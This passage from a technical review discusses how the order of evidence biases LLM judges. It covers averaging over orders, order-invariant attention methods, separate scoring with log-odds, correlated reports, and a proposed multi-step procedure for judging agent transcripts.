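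Two calls cover both orders of a pair of answers, but the result depends on how the software combines the judge's outputs. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Taking a verdict from each call produces a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.65, so A wins. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could declare ties. Averaging first raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, with a tie counting as half right. The method needs no extra calls, but the developer must have access to the probabilities.

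Repeating one order is a poor substitute for varying it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five votes from Qwen3-1.7B were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. The gain was small because the votes tended to share the same errors. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, using ten balanced orders of the score options in a rubric brought the scores closer to people's ratings. Ten repeats of one order at temperature zero achieved only 8% of that gain. Among the judges that benefited, three different orders achieved about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five achieved about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

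The benefit was clearest for judges with a strong bias. Scores from ten balanced orders agreed detectably better with people than scores from ten repeats in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The same experiments also showed an order effect that shuffling the score options doesn't address. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria shifted the average score on one of them by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

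Averaging over candidate orders also helps when a judge supplies rewards for training. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) varied the number of orders averaged for each reward. On one task, the trained model's accuracy was 79.0% with one order, 80.9% with two and 81.0% with three or four. Each additional order requires another judge call for every output sampled in training, so two was the sensible choice for that task.

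These controls don't correct biases unrelated to order, such as a judge being lenient whatever order it sees. *CyclicJudge* (2026) argues that only averaging across different judges reduces that kind of error.

### How many orders Theorem 3 requires

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu argue that removing order effects completely is impractical. Their Theorem 3 states that averaging over every order of n pieces of evidence takes a number of runs that grows at least as fast as n!, and that averaging over k random orders leaves a "residual bias" of at most C/√k. C is the standard deviation of the judge's probability across orders, which is at most 1/2. Keeping the residual bias down to ε therefore takes about C²/ε² random orders.

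| Standard deviation across orders (C) | Orders for an error of 0.10 | For 0.05 | For 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (worst case) | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |

According to the paper, getting the error down to 0.01 takes "on the order of" 10,000 orderings of the evidence in the worst case, but its formula gives 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500. Even 2,500 are needed only if the judge gives an answer a probability of 1 in half the orderings and 0 in the other half.

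The term "residual bias" is also misleading, because C/√k measures sampling error. If software picks the orders at random, the expected result equals the average over all orders, so it favours neither early nor late evidence. Averaging across cases also reduces the error. With C = 0.1 and four orders per case, the typical error is 0.05 for one case but only 0.0016 for the average of 1,000 cases. If favourable evidence comes first in every case, adding more cases doesn't reduce the error. A developer who only needs an average benchmark score could therefore use one random order per case, but would need several for a verdict on a particular agent.

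Computation grows factorially when every order is added up one by one, and ten pieces of evidence have 3,628,800 orders. The proof doesn't rule out getting the same average with less computation. If a piece's weight in the log-odds depends only on its place, ten rotations give the same average log-odds as all 3,628,800 orders. Under the contrast rule, a piece's weight also depends on what the judge has already read, so rotations would only approximate the full average.

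If software always sorts the evidence the same way, such as by file name, every order of arrival produces the same prompt, so a single run gives a score that doesn't depend on that order. The judge may still give more weight to files whose names come early in the alphabet, so weighting the evidence equally requires extra runs with the files in other orders.

### Making the model insensitive to order

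The proof of Theorem 3 allows another solution, which is to change how attention works. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this without retraining the model. In its method, PINE, the developer marks the pieces whose order shouldn't matter, such as two answers. Tokens in each piece can then draw on all the other pieces, wherever those appear in the prompt. Within a piece, the causal mask still applies, so the model can read sentences normally.

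PINE also assigns the pieces new positions. For each piece, it calculates how well the others match it, without positional encoding, and places the best matches nearest. Because no step uses the original order, the vectors at each layer don't depend on it, and neither does the final output.

The researchers tested PINE on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in percent on its reasoning questions, including the average of the two fixed orders.

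| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The paper compares PINE with a random order and finds gains of 6 to 9 points for these judges. But accuracy in a random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for both Llama models it was lower than in either one. Compared with that average, PINE gained almost nothing for Llama-3-8B and 3.5 to 6.4 points for the other three judges. Across all of RewardBench, PINE's gains over a random order were mostly 1 to 3 points, and Qwen1.5-72B did slightly worse with PINE.

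For two answers, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run, or about as long as judging both orders. Using Llama-3-8B, it was also more accurate on the reasoning questions than combining the two orders (73.4% against 69.0%). The slowdown grows with the number of pieces. When a model answered questions from 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as an ordinary run and was 2.0 points less accurate on average. With 10 documents, it was 1.2 points more accurate than an ordinary run.

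*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) prevents the pieces in a set from attending directly to one another and starts every piece at the same position number. If a list of options begins at position 6, the first token of each option has position 6. The rest of the prompt can attend to all the options, and the researchers proved that the order of the options can't affect the answer.

These changes are large enough that the model needs further training, which took one to four hours on a single GPU for each model and test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the ordinary version of Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% across orders, but only 26.9% with the worst order for each question. The Set-LLM version scored 65.0% in every order. Across five models and four tests, one run of Set-LLM beat a majority vote over many orders in 16 of 20 comparisons. That vote takes 24 runs for a question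 with four options.

Even when a model is proven to be unaffected by order, small differences can remain in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Egressy and Stühmer avoided visible differences by running their models at 32-bit precision, which takes longer. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave candidates shared positions in a 16-bit model and removed the remaining variation by fixing the order of the attention calculations. Fixing the calculation order alone did not remove the order effect in an ordinary model.

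PINE, Set-LLM and projecting out a position direction all require access to the model's internals, and the projection worked inconsistently on reward models. PINE and Set-LLM also leave the order within each piece unchanged, so if the pieces are two agents' transcripts, the judge could still give too much weight to the end of each one. A developer could instead mark each item of evidence as a piece, but neither method's experiments tested a judge that had to weigh evidence for and against a single claim.

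### Scoring pieces separately

A judge can't show an evidence-order effect if it sees only one piece at a time. It scores each piece alone, and software combines the results:

log-odds = b + (ℓ₁ − b) + (ℓ₂ − b) + …

Here b is the judge's log-odds with no evidence, and ℓₖ is its log-odds after reading only piece k. For example, if the claim is that an agent completed its task correctly, and the judge initially gives this a probability of 20%, then b = −1.39.

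| Piece | Probability after this piece alone | Log-odds | Change from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing test | 50% | 0.00 | +1.39 |
| User's complaint | 11% | −2.08 | −0.69 |
| Reviewer's approval | 43% | −0.29 | +1.10 |
| Warning in a log | 14% | −1.79 | −0.41 |

The changes add up to +1.39 in any order, which brings the total log-odds to 0, or a probability of 50%. Subtracting b from each piece's log-odds is important because adding the four log-odds directly would count the low starting probability four times and give about 2%.

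*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) recommends dividing the work between a model and software in systems that draw conclusions from many sources. The model reads each source and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and a record of where the evidence came from. Software then estimates the reliability of each category from past cases, because models' stated confidence is often inaccurate.

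A fixed rule can still give poor results. Suppose a reader reports a problem in 90% of sources when the problem exists and in 20% when it doesn't, and the problem exists in 20% of cases. If two of three sources report it, the probability that it exists is 39%. If two of six do, the probability is only 0.1%, because four sources were checked and didn't report it. A rule that flags any case with two reports would flag both. Wu derived the log-odds rule to replace this kind of vote but did not deploy it. The system in the paper uses a weighted vote that breaks ties in favour of the latest source, so the software itself has an order effect.

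Separate scoring also removes context. A test failure may look serious until the judge reads that the test server was broken. Wu's system therefore gives the reader a summary of earlier sources, but this makes the scores depend on one another and could bring back an order effect. Wu prefers one combined prompt when the sources are few, similarly reliable and undisputed.

Asking a model to do the combining itself is less dependable. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), three models had to find the most common label among 2,000 items. Suggesting that the model count in groups and add up the counts helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overall, but the effect varied with the order of the items. All three models became less accurate when they wrote their own instructions.

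Nobody appears to have compared the order gap of a judge that reads all the evidence together with that of separate scoring. The arithmetic of separate scoring rules out an order effect, but whether its verdicts are more accurate is an open question. Separate scoring takes one call per piece of evidence and one for the starting belief, or five calls in the example.

### Several reports from one source

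Adding log-odds assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. If an agent runs a test once and mentions the result in three messages, separate scoring could count that test three times.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the evidential value of multiple reports from one source. In their experiment, each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence δ is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The table shows the value of three agreeing reports and the probability they justify if the starting belief is 50%.

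| Dependence (δ) | Worth in independent reports | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

If k reports are measurements whose errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Software could use this formula to make a rough adjustment for correlated reports, although someone has to estimate the correlation.

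A simpler remedy is to tell the judge to count each source once, but this can make its answers less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and so ignored useful evidence. Their answers, which had been almost exactly right without the instruction, were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of those cases, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

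The software should also record where each report came from, since a model may not judge this reliably. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a message's claimed source changes how much weight a model gives the message, even when nothing confirms the claim.

### Keeping cases and scores apart

Starting a new context for each case prevents carry-over entirely. Temkit recommends this for consequential decisions but notes that it costs more, because developers lose the discount that providers give on text their systems have already processed.

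Whether separate contexts save money depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Suppose there are 50 cases of 2,000 tokens each and 1,000 tokens of instructions. The judge reads 150,000 tokens if each case has its own context and 101,000 if all the cases are in one prompt. In a single conversation that adds one case at a time, it reads about 2.6 million, because every call includes all the earlier cases. Separate contexts are much cheaper than a conversation without the discount, and about 50% more expensive than one large prompt.

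A developer who can't judge every item in a separate context could reserve separate contexts for borderline cases. Temkit suggests identifying these from the probabilities of the judge's first word, since earlier verdicts most affected items the judge was already uncertain about.

The evidence for interleaving good and bad cases is weaker. Temkit tested it on GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B, and verdicts didn't drift over the conversation. They did drift when the cases were sorted with the good ones first, but a perfect judge's verdicts would too, so the comparison doesn't show that interleaving helped. Compared with verdicts in fresh contexts, the average shift was 11.6 percentage points with interleaving and 1.5 with sorting. Some of the shifts in the sorted list may have cancelled out, but these results give no reason to think interleaving can replace fresh contexts.

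Withholding earlier scores has better support, since most of the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested gave lower ratings after seeing a failing score. Showing a judge its previous score so that it can check itself does little to reduce order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, this reduced the preference for certain positions by only 6%, while telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%. Giving the judge two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

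A judge that can't see its earlier scores has to reread the earlier evidence. For a transcript of 40 messages with 1,000 tokens each, a judge that carries a running score forward reads about 40,000 tokens, while one that rereads the transcript so far for each new score reads 820,000. If the developer needs only one verdict, a single reading at the end requires neither earlier scores nor rereading.

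A final score from a fresh context can also serve as a check on a running score. In the criminal cases that Bessis and colleagues used, a halfway rating widened the order gap, so a large difference between the two scores may indicate an order effect. Agreement is less informative, because both methods could give too little weight to the same message. Nobody seems to have tested this check on agent transcripts.

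### A procedure for transcripts

Most controls for evidence order assume the pieces can be reordered freely, but many events in a transcript can't be. The following procedure combines several of the controls above while keeping track of when events happened. Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure.

1. Number every message and split the transcript into episodes, such as separate support requests, keeping the messages within each in order.
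2. Extract the evidence from each episode in a fresh context. Have a model quote everything that bears on the claim, with the message number, the source and whether it counts for or against. It should not give a verdict.
3. Join related items into bundles. A warning and the deletion that ignored it belong together, in time order, even if they come from different episodes. So do repeated reports of one test.
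4. Have a judge score the bundles in several orders, each time in a fresh context. The instructions stay in the same place and explain that the message numbers, not the order of the list, show when events happened.
5. Average the scores and compare the orders.
6. Have the judge read the full transcript once in its original order, to catch anything that the extraction missed.
7. Send the case to a person or a more thorough judge if the scores depend strongly on order, or if the full reading leads to a different verdict.

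Four orders are enough to detect both a preference for one end and neglect of the middle. Suppose there are eight bundles, four for the claim and four against, each changing the log-odds by 0.5. The table shows the final belief of two imaginary judges who start at 50%. The first gives half weight to the first four places, and the second gives half weight to the middle four.

| Order of the bundles | Judge that favours late evidence | Judge that neglects the middle |
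|---|---|---|
| Against first, for last | 73% | 50% |
| For first, against last | 27% | 50% |
| For in the middle, against at both ends | 50% | 27% |
| Against in the middle, for at both ends | 50% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The first two orders give the order gap, and the other two show whether the model neglects evidence in the middle. Across the four orders, each position holds evidence for the claim twice and evidence against it twice, so the position weights cancel in the average.

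The threshold for further review must allow for chance. Suppose the judge gives marks from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between repeated scores, as in Yagubyan's experiment. With two runs per order, the difference between the mean scores for two orders also has a standard deviation of 0.6. Flagging a transcript when either of the two comparisons shows a difference of at least 1.2 points would flag about one transcript in ten even if order had no effect.

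Consider a transcript of 120,000 tokens with 12 episodes, 3,000 tokens of extracted evidence and 1,000 tokens of instructions per call.

| Step | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Extract evidence from 12 episodes | 12 | 132,000 |
| Join related items | 1 | 4,000 |
| Judge four orders, twice each | 8 | 32,000 |
| Read the full transcript | 1 | 121,000 |
| Total | 22 | 289,000 |

This takes 22 times as many calls as a single reading but only about 2.4 times as many tokens, because the repeated judgments use the short list of evidence. Eight readings of the full transcript would take 968,000 tokens. A developer could save calls by running each order once and repeating the runs only if the results disagree, which reduces the minimum to 18 calls.

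Extraction is probably the weakest step. If the model leaves out an incident, none of the eight judgments will account for it, and they may all agree on the wrong verdict. The full reading offers some protection, but that judge may also overlook the incident, especially in a long transcript. Message numbers can also introduce bias if the judge gives later events more weight, and averaging can't remove this bias because the numbers stay the same in every order.

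The procedure also requires bundles that can be reordered. If an agent spends the whole transcript fixing one program, almost every event may depend on an earlier one, leaving a single bundle. The developer then has to keep the original order, and can only compare final scores with running scores or test the judge separately by inserting known faults at different depths.
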